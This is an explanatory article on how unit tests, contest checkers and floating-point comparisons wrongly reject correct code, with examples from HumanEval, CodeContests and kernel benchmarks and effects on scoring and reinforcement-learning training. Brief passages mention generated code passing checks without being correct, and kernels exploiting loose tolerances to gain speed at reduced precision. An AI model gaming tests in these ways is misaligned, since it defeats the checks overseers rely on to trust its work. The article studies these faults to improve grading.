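# False rejection of correct code by flaky, over-specific or single-answer tests

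## How a test suite can reject correct code

False rejection occurs when automatic tests mark a program as wrong even though it does what its task statement describes. The opposite error, false acceptance, occurs when the tests pass a wrong program. Both errors matter for artificial intelligence because developers use tests to train language models to write code and to measure how well they write it.

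A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected output. For example, a unit test for a function that adds two numbers might call it with 2 and 3 and check that it returns 5. A test suite is a collection of such tests, and a program normally has to pass all of them. Task authors often produce the expected outputs by writing a reference solution, which they believe to be correct, and recording what it returns. A hidden test suite is one that the person or model writing the program cannot see. Graders hide it so that nobody can write a program that handles only the listed inputs.

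Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, graded models by running their code against tests. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. At the time, most researchers scored generated code by how closely its text matched a reference solution. That method can reject correct programs, since many different programs do the same job. Chen and colleagues found that programs with the wrong behaviour often scored higher on BLEU, a measure of textual overlap, than programs with the right behaviour. Part of the case for tests was that they would stop graders from rejecting correct code for looking unlike the reference, but tests can themselves require code to resemble the reference.

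Passing a test suite doesn't prove that code is correct. A suite tries a few inputs out of a usually unlimited number and compares the results by a rule that someone chose. Most attention has gone to the shortage of inputs, which can let incorrect code pass. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests, and GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. One program that failed the new tests was supposed to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order, but it got the order wrong on some inputs, none of which appeared in the original tests. A faulty comparison rule can cause the opposite error and reject correct code.

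### The suite as a classifier

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, treat a test suite as a classifier: it sorts programs into two bins, and one can ask how often it picks the right bin. Suppose a model writes 200 programs, 80 of them correct, with these (invented) results:

| | Tests accept | Tests reject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program is correct | 60 | 20 (false rejections) |
| Program is wrong | 6 (false acceptances) | 114 |

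The true positive rate is the share of correct programs that the tests accept, here 60 out of 80, or 75%. The tests reject the other 25%, which is the false rejection rate. The true negative rate is the share of wrong programs that the tests reject, here 114 out of 120, or 95%. The tests accept the other 5%, which is the false acceptance rate.

Of the 134 programs that the tests rejected, 20 were correct, or about 15%. This figure is easy to confuse with the 25% above, which has a different denominator. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders, cites an audit of some 226,000 rejected answers, of which 38.5% were correct. That percentage is also a share of rejections, and converting it to a false rejection rate requires knowing how many correct answers the grader accepted.

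"False positive" and "false negative" can have opposite meanings in machine learning and software testing. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, follow the common usage in machine learning, where a false negative is a rejected correct answer and a false positive is an accepted wrong one. Software testers often use "false positive" for a test that fails correct code, as Liu and colleagues do in passing. The terms "false rejection" and "false acceptance" avoid this confusion.

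Filling in the table requires knowing which programs are correct. Wang and colleagues had contest submissions already labeled correct or incorrect. Without labels, someone has to read the programs.

They also attach different causes to the two rates. A low true negative rate mostly means that the tests cover too little, and a low true positive rate mostly means that a test is itself flawed. More tests can cure thin coverage, but they cannot raise the true positive rate, because a program must pass every test and so each new one can only turn acceptances into rejections. If each of 20 tests wrongly fails a correct program 1% of the time, independently of the others, the suite's true positive rate is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%. With 100 such tests it is about 37%. (Real faults overlap, with several tests failing the same programs, so a real suite with that failure rate per test would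 probably do better than this.)

### One correct function and four bad tests

Suppose the task is to return any two entries in a list of numbers that add up to a given target. The list always contains such a pair. Here is a correct solution in Python.

```python
def find_pair(numbers, target):
    seen = set()
    for x in numbers:
        if target - x in seen:
            return [x, target - x]
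        seen.add(x)
```

It walks through the list once, remembers what it has passed, and stops as soon as the current number completes a pair. Suppose the author of the task wrote a different reference solution, one that compares each entry with every later entry, from left to right. That is also correct, though slower on long lists. The author then records what the reference returns and writes this test:

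```python
assert find_pair([1, 4, 6, 9], 10) == [1, 9]
```

The task asks for any two numbers in a list that add up to 10. The reference solution returns 1 and 9. The one-pass solution reaches 6 before 9 and returns 6 and 4, because 4 came earlier in the list. Both answers are correct, but the test stores only 1 and 9, so the one-pass solution fails.

An input with a single valid pair does not necessarily help:

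```python
assert find_pair([2, 7, 20], 9) == [2, 7]
```

The one-pass solution returns the same two numbers as `[7, 2]`. Python takes order into account when comparing lists, so the program fails the test even though the task statement doesn't specify an order. Sorting both lists before the comparison would fix this test but not the previous one, which needs a checker, a program that takes the input and the output and determines whether the output is valid.

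Next, suppose the reference solution has a helper function called `make_lookup`, and the test file begins like this:

```python
from solution import find_pair, make_lookup
```

A program without a function of that name fails here before Python compares any outputs. The task statement gives no hint of the name, so a solver could pass only by guessing it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents a real case, in which the tests for a change to pylint, a tool that inspects Python code, import a function called `get_annotation` that the problem description never mentions. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* had already identified overly specific tests as a fault of SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixes from open-source projects. A test is over-specific if it enforces an implementation detail absent from the task, so the test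 that fixes the order of the pair is over-specific too.

The last of the four involves the clock:

```python
start = time.perf_counter()
find_pair(big_list, big_target)
assert time.perf_counter() - start < 1.0
```

Suppose a test has a one-second limit, and a correct function takes 0.8 seconds on an idle machine but 1.3 seconds when other jobs compete for the processor. Whether the function passes then depends on what else the machine is doing. A test that can pass on one run and fail on the next, with no change to the code, is called flaky. Graders still need time limits to stop programs that never finish, and some tasks require fast code. EvalPlus, the grading software that Liu and colleagues released, bases its limit on a minimum time (one second by default) and a multiple of the reference solution's running time (four by default). Even so, its documentation warns that results can vary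 widely on slow machines and advises against running 64 tests in parallel on a four-core machine.

Whether a test wrongly rejects a program depends on the task statement. If the statement had read "return the two entries in the order in which they appear in the list", the test for `[2, 7]` would be right and the one-pass program wrong. Real statements are rarely this precise. Liu and colleagues complain that HumanEval's descriptions often leave open which inputs are legal, so a capable model can read the task differently from whoever wrote the tests and fail. They wrote explicit input conditions for 83 of the 164 problems (for example, that a number must be greater than zero) and discarded generated test inputs that broke them. For larger codebases, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* treats a rejection as false when the test enforces a requirement that a programmer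 could not reasonably infer, and notes that nearby code and the project's conventions often settle an apparent ambiguity. That seems a sensible standard, but it makes some false rejections a matter of judgement.

### Wrong answer keys

In the four tests above, every expected output is a valid answer. A test can also expect a wrong answer, such as one that expects `find_pair([1, 4, 6, 9], 10)` to return 1 and 8. No correct program passes such a test, and a checker or a faster machine would not help, so someone has to correct the expected output.

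The best-known example comes from HumanEval. In 2023 Liu and colleagues wrote their own solution to each problem, compared it with the original reference solution on many inputs, and investigated the disagreements. They found 18 defective reference solutions, 11% of the set. Ten had wrong logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were merely too slow.

One of the ten reference solutions checks whether a date is valid. Its author meant to reject a date if the month has 30 days and the day is either below 1 or above 30, but left out a pair of brackets. Python binds "and" more tightly than "or", so the line rejects any day above 30 in every month, including valid dates such as December 31, 1999.

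The 11% figure counts defective reference programs, not tests that failed correct code. HumanEval's original tests for the date problem contained no input that exposed the mistake, so a correct program could pass them. The mistake leads to false rejections when somebody runs the faulty reference on new inputs and stores the results as expected outputs. Liu and colleagues planned to generate extra tests this way on a large scale, so they first rewrote and tested all 164 reference solutions. The three slow solutions would not have produced wrong outputs even if they had been left unchanged.

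### What the error does to a score and to a training run

The first use of tests is in benchmarks, where false rejection makes a model look weaker than it is. In the table of 200 programs, the model was right 40% of the time, but the tests accepted only 66 programs, for a score of 33%. Without the six false acceptances, the score would have been 30%.

The balance between the two errors depends on how good the model is. If a weaker model got only 10% of its programs right, the same suite would accept 75% of those and 5% of the rest, giving a score of 12%, which is too high. At these rates, the suite overstates the accuracy of any model that is right less than about 17% of the time and understates that of every better one. A perfect model would score 75%. A benchmark's false rejections can therefore go unnoticed while models are weak, then limit scores as models improve, until the remaining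 failures are due more to the tests than to the models.

MBPP+, EvalPlus's extended version of an older set of short Python problems, had a mild version of this problem because some tasks inherited wrong tests from the original. According to the EvalPlus release log, the maintainers cut the set from 399 tasks to 378 in April 2024 and told users to expect scores about 4 percentage points higher. The documentation also lists improvements to the reference outputs, which may account for part of the gain, but the removals alone could account for all of it. If a model scored 70% on the old set and failed all 21 removed tasks, removing them would raise its score to 73.9%.

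Understating a model's coding ability can be unsafe. OpenAI uses coding benchmarks to help decide whether a model is safe to release, and a developer that underestimates what its model can do may also underestimate what precautions it needs.

The other use is training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes many attempts, called rollouts, at a problem. An automatic check scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of a family of open language models, named the method and applied it to mathematics problems and to instructions with checkable constraints. For programming problems, the check is usually a test suite. In the training runs of Wang and colleagues, a program that passed every test earned +1 and any other program earned −1.

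With that scoring, if the suite contains the test that stores only 1 and 9, the one-pass solution to the pair problem earns −1, the same as a program that crashes on the first line. The slower reference method earns +1. Training then steers the model away from a correct algorithm. The overall harm has to be measured, and it depends a good deal on whether the wrong rejections fall at random or keep hitting the same kind of program.

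Some accounts of the method leave out false rejection. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the reward as free of the errors of a learned judge and gives as its "only failure mode" a solution that passes the check without being correct. Gupta and Joshi count both errors, but they too think that unit tests err mainly by accepting wrong code, whereas the answer checkers used for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Their evidence comes largely from HumanEval, MBPP and SWE-bench, where thin tests accept wrong programs. They add that the direction of the error depends on what a checker tests and who built it. At least one large exception to the pattern is CodeContests, a collection of programming-contest problems, where Wang and colleagues found thousands of problems whose tests rejected nearly every correct submission.

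## CodeContests: problems with many valid outputs and one stored answer

CodeContests is a set of 13,610 programming-contest problems that DeepMind released in 2022 with AlphaCode, its system for writing contest programs. Each problem comes with tests, and most also come with contestants' submissions, labeled correct or incorrect. Developers like such problems as training data because they are hard and a computer can check the answers.

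CodeContests tests reject so many correct programs partly because the answer to many contest problems is an object instead of a number, such as a route across a map, a schedule, or a way to split a set into two equal halves. Usually several objects meet the requirements. The problem's author could add a tie-breaking rule, but contestants would then spend time on something unrelated to the algorithm, so they can normally print any valid answer.

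Wang and colleagues say that about a quarter of problems on Codeforces, a large contest site, have many valid outputs, but they cite no source. *Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repeats the figure in nearly the same words, so the two estimates are probably not independent. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that six of 39 problems (15%) from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad contests allow several outputs. With so few problems, that count is compatible with a true share of a quarter.

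### One graph, six valid orders

A standard example is topological sorting, the task of ordering jobs to satisfy a list of constraints. Each job is a node in a graph, and an edge from 1 to 2 means that job 1 must come before job 2. The graph must not contain a cycle, because no order could satisfy all the constraints in it.

Take four nodes and two edges, one from 1 to 2 and one from 3 to 4. There are 24 ways to arrange four nodes, and six of them respect both edges:

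```
1 2 3 4      1 3 2 4      1 3 4 2
3 1 2 4      3 1 4 2      3 4 1 2
```

Suppose the reference solution always takes the lowest-numbered job that is ready. It prints 1 2 3 4, and the author stores that line as the expected output. Four textbook methods, all correct, give these results:

| Method | Output | Matches the stored line? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the lowest-numbered ready job | 1 2 3 4 | Yes |
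| Keep ready jobs in a queue and take the oldest | 1 3 2 4 | No |
| Keep ready jobs in a stack and take the newest | 3 4 1 2 | No |
| Search depth-first and put each finished job at the front | 3 4 1 2 | No |

A string comparison rejects three of the four programs. If six contestants had each printed a different valid order, it would reject five. The programs that pass happen to break ties the way the author did, and a program that uses a stack will probably fail on the next graph too.

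Storing every valid order is impractical because n nodes can have up to n! of them, as happens when the graph has no edges. That is 24 orders for four nodes, 3,628,800 for ten, and more than two quintillion for twenty. The author could use only graphs with exactly one valid order, such as a chain from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, but then a program that mishandles branching graphs might pass.

### How a checker works

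A checker tests the property that the statement asks for. For topological sorting it can be very short:

```python
def check(n, edges, output):
    if sorted(output) != list(range(1, n + 1)):
        return False      # a job is missing, repeated or unknown
    position = {job: i for i, job in enumerate(output)}
    for before, after in edges:
        if position[before] > position[after]:
            return False  # the output breaks this constraint
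    return True
```

It accepts all six valid orders and rejects the other 18. It needs no stored answer because the input contains all the information needed to check whether an order is valid.

If a problem asks for the best object, the checker usually also needs something from the reference answer. In Codeforces problem 152E, the contestant gets a grid of flower beds and must cover some squares with concrete to connect certain marked squares while killing as few flowers as possible. Several plans can tie for the lowest loss. The checker that Wang and colleagues print for this problem reads only the minimum loss from the reference answer and ignores the reference plan. It adds up the flowers under the contestant's plan and compares the total with the number the contestant printed and with the minimum. Then it confirms that the plan covers every marked square and connects them all with concrete.

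That checker uses testlib, a C++ library that Codeforces developed for people who set contest problems. A checker written with testlib gets three streams: the test input, the contestant's output and the reference answer. The library supplies functions that read a number or a word from any of them, and the checker ends with a verdict and a message. For the flower beds it has three possible verdicts. Besides "correct" and "wrong answer" there is "fail", which testlib reserves for faults on the organisers' side. A valid plan that beats the supposed minimum would mean that the reference answer is wrong, and the organisers need to know that. (A language model wrote this particular checker, and it put the steps in a slightly odd order. A contestant who covers nothing and reports a loss of 0 also triggers "fail", because the program compares totals before it looks at the marked squares. The submission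 doesn't pass either way.)

Contest sites have long used special judges, which are programs written to check the outputs of a particular problem, while ordinary judges compare text. Even problems with one answer benefit from a little flexibility, and Wang and colleagues argue that every problem should have some kind of checker. Their eight stock checkers include one that ignores differences in spacing, one that accepts either "YES" or "yes", and several that compare decimal numbers within a tolerance. CodeContests contained many problems written for special judges but did not include the judges.

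### Running 1.72 million submissions

Contest sites publish their problem statements and let visitors read submitted programs, but most keep the full tests private. Most of the tests in CodeContests therefore had to be generated by mutating existing inputs. Fu and colleagues describe a program that flipped bits, randomly raised or lowered integers, and swapped or changed characters in strings. This produced about 100 tests per problem.

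Wang and colleagues checked these tests against the contestants' own submissions. For each problem they sampled up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect programs, and they kept the 10,166 problems that had at least ten of each. This gave them 1.72 million programs labeled correct or incorrect. They ran every program on the CodeContests tests and on CodeContests+, a new set of tests they had built for the same problems. The experiment took more than 300 million program runs on a cluster with 25,000 processor cores.

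On more than 4,000 problems, the CodeContests tests accepted at most 10% of correct programs (a true positive rate of at most 0.1) and rejected at least 90% of incorrect ones (a true negative rate of at least 0.9). A suite that rejected every program without running it would have rates of 0 and 1. Anyone who tried these suites only on incorrect programs would have rated them excellent, which may be one reason the fault went unnoticed for so long.

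Wang and colleagues also checked the test inputs, using a validator that a language model wrote for each problem. A validator is a program that determines whether an input obeys the limits in the problem statement, for example that a graph has no cycles or that a number is at most 1,000. Only 0.79 million of the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests passed, or 67.1%. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, got a similar 71.4% on a sample of 2,000 problems with validators they had corrected, so the finding doesn't depend on one team's tools.

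### Invalid inputs and missing checkers

Wang and colleagues name two causes for the mass rejections: invalid inputs and missing checkers. They need different repairs.

A mutation can make an input invalid. In the earlier graph, with edges from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4, lowering the final 4 by one makes the second edge run from 3 to 3. Job 3 must now come before itself, so no valid order exists. The program with a queue never adds job 3 to its queue and prints only three jobs, 1 4 2. The depth-first program skips the new edge because job 3 is already marked as visited, and it prints 4 3 1 2. Neither program has a bug, since the problem statement promised a graph without cycles. But the reference solution's output on this input becomes the expected output, so a correct program passes only if it happens to print the same thing. On other problems, an invalid input can crash a program. A checker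 can't help with invalid inputs like this one, because there is no valid output for it to accept. The author has to use a validator to remove them.

A validator would find nothing wrong with a test that only lacks a checker, because its input is legal.

The paper doesn't break down the 4,000 problems by cause. If a quarter of the 10,166 problems have several valid answers, that is about 2,500 problems. Even if every one of them rejected nearly all correct programs, more than 1,400 of the 4,000 would remain, and invalid inputs are the likely cause for those. This estimate depends on the unsourced figure of a quarter, and some problems surely have both faults.

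An invalid input also doesn't necessarily cause a rejection. If the invalid third of the tests were spread evenly, each problem would have about 33 bad tests out of about 100, yet more than half the problems did not have mass rejections. The bad inputs are probably concentrated in problems with complicated constraints, which random mutation easily breaks. Many must also be harmless. For example, if a problem allows at most 100 numbers and the input has 101, most correct programs will still print the right answer.

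Two later studies measured false rejection on CodeContests and similar collections. In *AutoCode*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran 195,988 human submissions, half of them correct, on 7,538 problems. Shi and colleagues used 1,000 problems with an ordinary judge and 1,000 with a special judge. Before measuring, they removed invalid inputs from every test set and used corrected checkers for the special-judge problems. The table gives false rejection rates, which for the second study are computed from its true positive rates. TACO and HardTests are two other collections whose makers used language models to produce the tests.

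| Test set | 7,538 problems | Ordinary judge, after repairs | Special judge, after repairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeContests | 46.3% | 1.0% | 15.3% |
| TACO | 26.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| HardTests | 25.8% | 1.7% | 13.4% |
| CodeContests+ | 31.6% | 4.0% | 3.4% |

The CodeContests row looks like a neat confirmation: take out the invalid inputs, add good checkers, and most of the false rejection disappears. The CodeContests+ row spoils it somewhat. On the special-judge problems, CodeContests+ wrongly rejected just 4.7% of correct programs even before the repairs, which is nowhere near 31.6%. So a large part of the gap between the studies must come from the choice of problems and submissions or from how each team ran them. Shi and colleagues used only C++ programs and copied the Windows compilers and settings of Codeforces. A program that relies on its original compiler, or that runs more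 slowly elsewhere, can fail a perfect test suite. This is a guess, but the AutoCode results hint at something similar. Tests written with that method had a false rejection rate of 14.1% on the 7,538 problems and only 1.2% on 720 recent Codeforces problems. (The recent set also had programs by language models in place of human ones, and a newer model wrote the tests.)

The percentages in the first column are therefore not very reliable as absolute rates. The finding about the 4,000 problems is more reliable, because Wang and colleagues ran the old and new tests on the same submissions and the same cluster, and mass rejection was much less prominent with the new tests.

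### Language models that write checkers

Deng and colleagues had experienced competitive programmers write the special judges for their six problems, and tested each one on a working contest server before using it. That is manageable for six problems, but CodeContests+ has 11,690, and covering a quarter of them would take nearly 3,000 checkers. The makers of large sets have instead used language models to write checkers, which then need to be verified themselves.

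For CodeContests+, a model reads the statement and determines whether the problem has several valid answers. If so, it writes a new checker with testlib; otherwise it picks one of the eight stock checkers. Wang and colleagues then test the checker on the sample input and output included in every contest statement, using the sample output as both the contestant's output and the reference answer. If the checker rejects it, the model gets the error message and tries again.

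This catches badly broken checkers, but plain string comparison would always pass it, since the two outputs are identical. The test therefore cannot detect a checker that rejects valid alternatives, which is the fault the new checkers are meant to fix. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that most of the remaining mistakes are in problems with several answers, and that these mistakes more often reject correct answers than accept wrong ones.

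Fu and colleagues add a review step. A model writes a checker in Python, and then a model checks it against the problem for logical errors and repairs them. They tried this on 700 special-judge problems with 100 test cases each and counted a checker as valid if it passed more than 95 of the 100. The review raised the number of valid checkers from 334 (48%) to 426 (61%). This is the most direct measurement of checker accuracy in these papers, and it still leaves about two in five problems without a valid checker. The pass mark is also lenient. If a checker wrongly rejected one valid output in 20, independently on each test, a correct program would pass all 86 tests of an average Klear-CodeTest problem only about 1% of the time. (Real mistakes would cluster on certain kinds of output, so some correct programs would do much better and others would always fail.) Fu and colleagues say the review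 mainly made validity checks stricter and error tolerances more reasonable, and they credit it with reducing false acceptance. It is less clear whether it also reduced false rejection.

Their second safeguard applies to the inputs. Each problem comes with two known-correct programs, and an input enters the test set only if both give consistent results on it. This removes many invalid inputs without a validator, because correct programs often give different results on invalid inputs. But two programs that work alike can agree on an invalid input. They can also agree on one of several valid outputs, so these problems still need a checker. In the example above, the stack program and the depth-first program both print 3 4 1 2, and a test that stored that line as the only answer would reject the other two methods.

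AutoCode chooses each problem's checker from three candidates written by a model. The model first writes 40 trial cases, each with a valid input, a plausible output that may contain mistakes, the reference solution's output and the verdict that a good checker should give. The candidate that matches the most of these verdicts goes into the test set. AutoCode selects validators in the same way, using ten valid inputs and 30 that narrowly break a rule. Unlike the sample-output test, the 40 cases can expose a checker that is too strict, provided that they include valid outputs that differ from the reference. However, the same model writes the cases, the expected verdicts and the candidates, so one misreading of the problem statement could affect all three.

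Zhou and colleagues tested what the competition adds by removing parts of it. On the 720 recent problems, the whole system's false rejection rate rose from 1.2% to 1.4% without the checker trials and to 1.3% without the validator trials. They call even such small gains important, but the 1.2% has a margin of error of 0.3 points, so the experiment doesn't show that the trials help. Removing the better prompts made a clearer difference, raising the rate to 2.9%. Perhaps the strong model used here (GPT-5 in its most thorough setting) writes a good checker at the first attempt. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the trials mainly help weaker models.

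### Attacking the checkers

On Codeforces, contestants can "hack" a rival's program by finding a valid input on which it fails. CodeHacker uses a language model to hack submitted programs, but the model first attacks the judging tools. It reads a checker's code and tries to make the checker accept a wrong output that looks right, perhaps one with the correct format and a wrong value. It also tries to make the checker reject a valid output that differs from the reference, such as the same items in reverse order. If either attack succeeds, the model uses that case to rewrite the checker, then resumes the attacks until a set number in a row fail. The model attacks and repairs validators in the same way, using legal and illegal inputs.

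The attacking model could misjudge which outputs are valid and break a good checker while trying to repair it. Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping the attack inputs tiny, making the model derive the right output step by step, and having a second model audit the derivation. They also reviewed all the modified checkers and validators by hand. In fewer than 5% of cases, a human expert had to write or patch the checker or validator, mostly for hard problems where checking an answer is itself difficult, such as determining whether two graphs have the same structure.

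On the 1,000 special-judge problems, CodeContests+ accepted 95.50% of correct programs with corrected validators alone and 96.62% with corrected checkers as well, so the new checkers removed about a quarter of the remaining false rejections. The true negative rate also rose, from 82.08% to 84.04%, which suggests that the old checkers had been accepting some incorrect programs as well as rejecting correct ones. These figures describe whole test suites, so they don't measure what share of the checkers was faulty.

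Some of the published faults are small. In Codeforces problem 25B, a contestant splits a phone number into groups of two or three digits separated by hyphens, and any such grouping is valid. The CodeContests+ checker deleted all spaces before looking at the groups, so it accepted outputs with stray spaces. The corrected version rejects any line that contains a space. Read literally, that includes a harmless space at the end of the line, which contest judges commonly ignore, so the fix may have made the checker slightly too strict.

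Two other cases concern validators. In problem 309C, the validator required values of at least 1, although the statement allows 0. Test authors who relied on it would have discarded valid inputs, and a program that mishandles 0 could then pass. The validator for problem 177C2 was too permissive. The statement limits the number of friendships to 100,000, but the validator allowed about two million, the most possible among 2,000 people. A correct program built for the stated limit might run out of time on such an input and fail.

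After repairing the tools, Shi and colleagues added inputs designed to break wrong programs. The true negative rate rose to 96.05%, while the true positive rate fell from 96.62% to 96.38%. They argue that this fall is not a rise in false rejection, because their labels come from the original contest verdicts and some "correct" programs have bugs that the contest's own tests missed. Wang and colleagues show one such program, for problem 392D, which passed the official tests but outputs 2 on one of their inputs, where the right answer is 3. Experts also inspected 600 of the CodeHacker inputs and found all of them valid. So it seems likely that at least some of the 0.24-point drop comes from real bugs, and that a perfect test suite would score a little under 100% against these labels.

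### Leaving the problems out

It takes less work to drop every problem that needs a special judge. Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, did this for TestCase-Eval, a benchmark of 500 Codeforces problems from 2024 that measures how well language models write inputs that expose faulty programs. They argued that allowing several valid outputs leads to inconsistent assessments. They also ran ten correct human-written programs on each remaining problem and required identical outputs.

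Ten programs are a much better safeguard than two. Different authors break ties in different ways, so if the inputs leave room for a choice, the programs' outputs will usually differ on a problem with several valid answers. The decision is also easy to defend for this benchmark, which scores a model by whether its input makes a faulty program fail. Without a checker, a faulty program that printed a valid but unusual answer would count as having failed.

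The rule excludes a whole kind of problem, whether the answers are hard or easy to check. Yang and colleagues' example of an excluded problem asks for four sticks, out of a given collection, that form a symmetrical trapezoid. With sticks of 5, 5, 5 and 10, the program can print the lengths in four different orders, and a larger collection may offer many other choices. A checker for this problem would be easy to write. It has to confirm that the sticks are in the collection, that two of them have equal length and can serve as the legs, and that the other two differ by less than the legs' combined length.

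If the one-quarter estimate is right, a training set built by this rule would lose a quarter of its Codeforces problems. The lost problems would be ones where the program has to construct something, so a model would get little practice at them. A benchmark built by the same rule could not measure how well a model solves them.

When a problem has labelled submissions, one can decide whether to keep it by how accurately its tests classify them, instead of by whether it has many valid answers. Wang and colleagues publish the true positive and true negative rates for each problem in CodeContests+, and offer a subset in which both are at least 0.9. This keeps problems with many valid answers as long as their checkers work, and also removes single-answer problems with bad tests. The method needs a fair number of correct programs per problem, preferably ones that solve it in different ways, because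 submissions reveal an overly strict checker only if one of them gives a valid answer that it rejects. Newly written problems have no submissions yet, so the choice is still between using a carefully tested special judge and leaving the problem out.

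## Numerical programs: exact comparison of floating-point results

Correct programs can produce different outputs for a problem with one right answer, because computers round most numbers that aren't whole. The usual format, double precision, keeps 53 significant binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. 0.1 has no finite binary expansion, just as one third has no finite decimal one, so the computer stores the nearest number it can represent, which is slightly more than 0.1. The stored value for 0.2 is also slightly too high, and the one for 0.3 is slightly too low. The computer rounds again after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order in which a program adds its terms.

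### Two ways to add three numbers

| Order | First sum | Final result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 | 0.30000000000000004 | 0.6000000000000001 |
| 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.6 |

In the second row, the errors in 0.2 and 0.3 cancel exactly. In the first row, the sum of 0.1 and 0.2 falls halfway between two numbers that the computer can represent. The processor breaks such ties by taking the number whose last binary digit is 0, which here is the higher one. Adding 0.3 produces another tie, and the processor rounds up again. The two final results are neighbours, with no other double-precision number between them, but an equality test still tells them apart:

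```python
def total_forwards(numbers):
    result = 0.0
    for x in numbers:
        result += x
    return result

def total_backwards(numbers):
    result = 0.0
    for x in reversed(numbers):
        result += x
    return result

assert total_backwards([0.1, 0.2, 0.3]) == 0.6   # passes
assert total_forwards([0.1, 0.2, 0.3]) == 0.6    # fails
```

If the reference solution had added forwards, the author would have stored 0.6000000000000001 and the backwards version would have failed. A task that requires a total doesn't specify the order of addition, so the equality test is over-specific. *PyBryt* (2021), which describes a tool for grading students' programs, gives an even shorter example, in which 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 is not equal to 1 in Python.

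Rounding also makes it harder to create tests. Fu and colleagues list floating-point errors among the reasons their two known-correct programs can give different outputs for the same input. If their filter compared outputs exactly, it would tend to discard the inputs on which rounding matters.

Some mismatches are purely textual. If a program prints "0.50" and the test stores "0.5", a string comparison rejects the output although the numbers are equal. Under the grading instructions of *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a data analysis benchmark, 25.7600 matches 25.76, but 0.12 does not match 0.125. Converting both strings to numbers handles the extra zeros, but not an answer written as "1/2". *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audited four checkers for mathematical answers by giving them rewritten versions of the reference answer. One checker, which cleans up the text and then compares strings,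 rejected 25.4% of the 1,725 rewrites involving fractions and decimals.

### Four rules for closeness

The usual remedy is a tolerance. If *a* is the program's output and *b* the expected value, these are the common rules:

- Absolute error: |a − b| ≤ ε
- Relative error: |a − b| ≤ ε·|b|
- Either error, the usual rule in programming contests: |a − b| ≤ ε·max(1, |b|)
- `isclose` in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work: |a − b| ≤ atol + rtol·|b|

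They can disagree even when every tolerance is set to 10⁻⁶:

| Expected | Output | Absolute | Relative | Either | NumPy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000.5 | reject | accept | accept | accept |
| 1 | 1.0000015 | reject | reject | reject | accept |
| 0.0000001 | 0.0000003 | accept | reject | accept | accept |

NumPy's rule adds the two allowances, so with equal settings it permits up to twice the error the contest rule does. It is also asymmetric, because the allowance depends only on *b*. With rtol at 10% and atol at zero, an output of 100 passes against an expected 111 (the difference is 11 and the allowance is 11.1), while an output of 111 fails against an expected 100 (the allowance is 10). At the small tolerances most tests use, swapping the two numbers rarely changes the result.

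For HumanEval, Liu and colleagues compare outputs exactly unless they are floating-point numbers, for which they use the absolute tolerance annotated in the original problem, or 10⁻⁶ if there is none. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ suits answers of ordinary size, but above about 8.6 billion, neighbouring double-precision numbers are more than 10⁻⁶ apart, so the test accepts only an exact match.

A tolerance can also allow for legitimate differences unrelated to rounding. One example in *SpatialBench* (2025), a benchmark of biological data analysis, expects 1,374,915 cells to remain after filtering and accepts any answer within 50 of that, because reasonable programs may apply the filters in different orders.

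### Results near zero and ill-conditioned problems

The exact value of 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 is 0, but a floating-point program that works from left to right returns about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, and one that does the subtraction first returns about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷. Both programs are correct, yet one result is twice the other, and a relative tolerance would reject both against an expected 0. An absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁶ accepts both. But on a task whose correct answers are all around 10⁻⁹, it would also accept a program that always returns 0.

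Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, explains why the relative error of a correct program has no upper limit. The rounding error of a sum grows with the size of its terms, while the sum itself can be tiny if the terms cancel.

Other problems are ill-conditioned, meaning that a small change in the input causes a large change in the answer. The equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001 have the solution x = 1, y = 1. Changing 2.0001 to 2.0002 changes the solution to x = 0, y = 2, so an error in that number is multiplied by 10,000 in the answer. In double precision the result is still accurate to about 11 decimal places. In single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits, just storing 2.0001 can shift the answer by about 0.001, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would reject correct programs.

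### Kernels for graphics processors

A kernel is a routine that runs in parallel on a graphics processor. Machine-learning kernels divide long sums among many threads, which changes the order of addition, and often store numbers in 16-bit formats. One of these formats, bfloat16, has eight significant binary digits, so the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.008.

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) asks a language model to speed up 250 pieces of code written with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, then runs the original and new versions on five random inputs and compares the outputs. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, report that the comparison is commonly done with a PyTorch function that applies NumPy's formula to every element, with tolerances of atol = rtol = 10⁻². *MultiKernelBench* (2025) uses the same values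 and notes that they allow kernels to gain speed by reducing precision.

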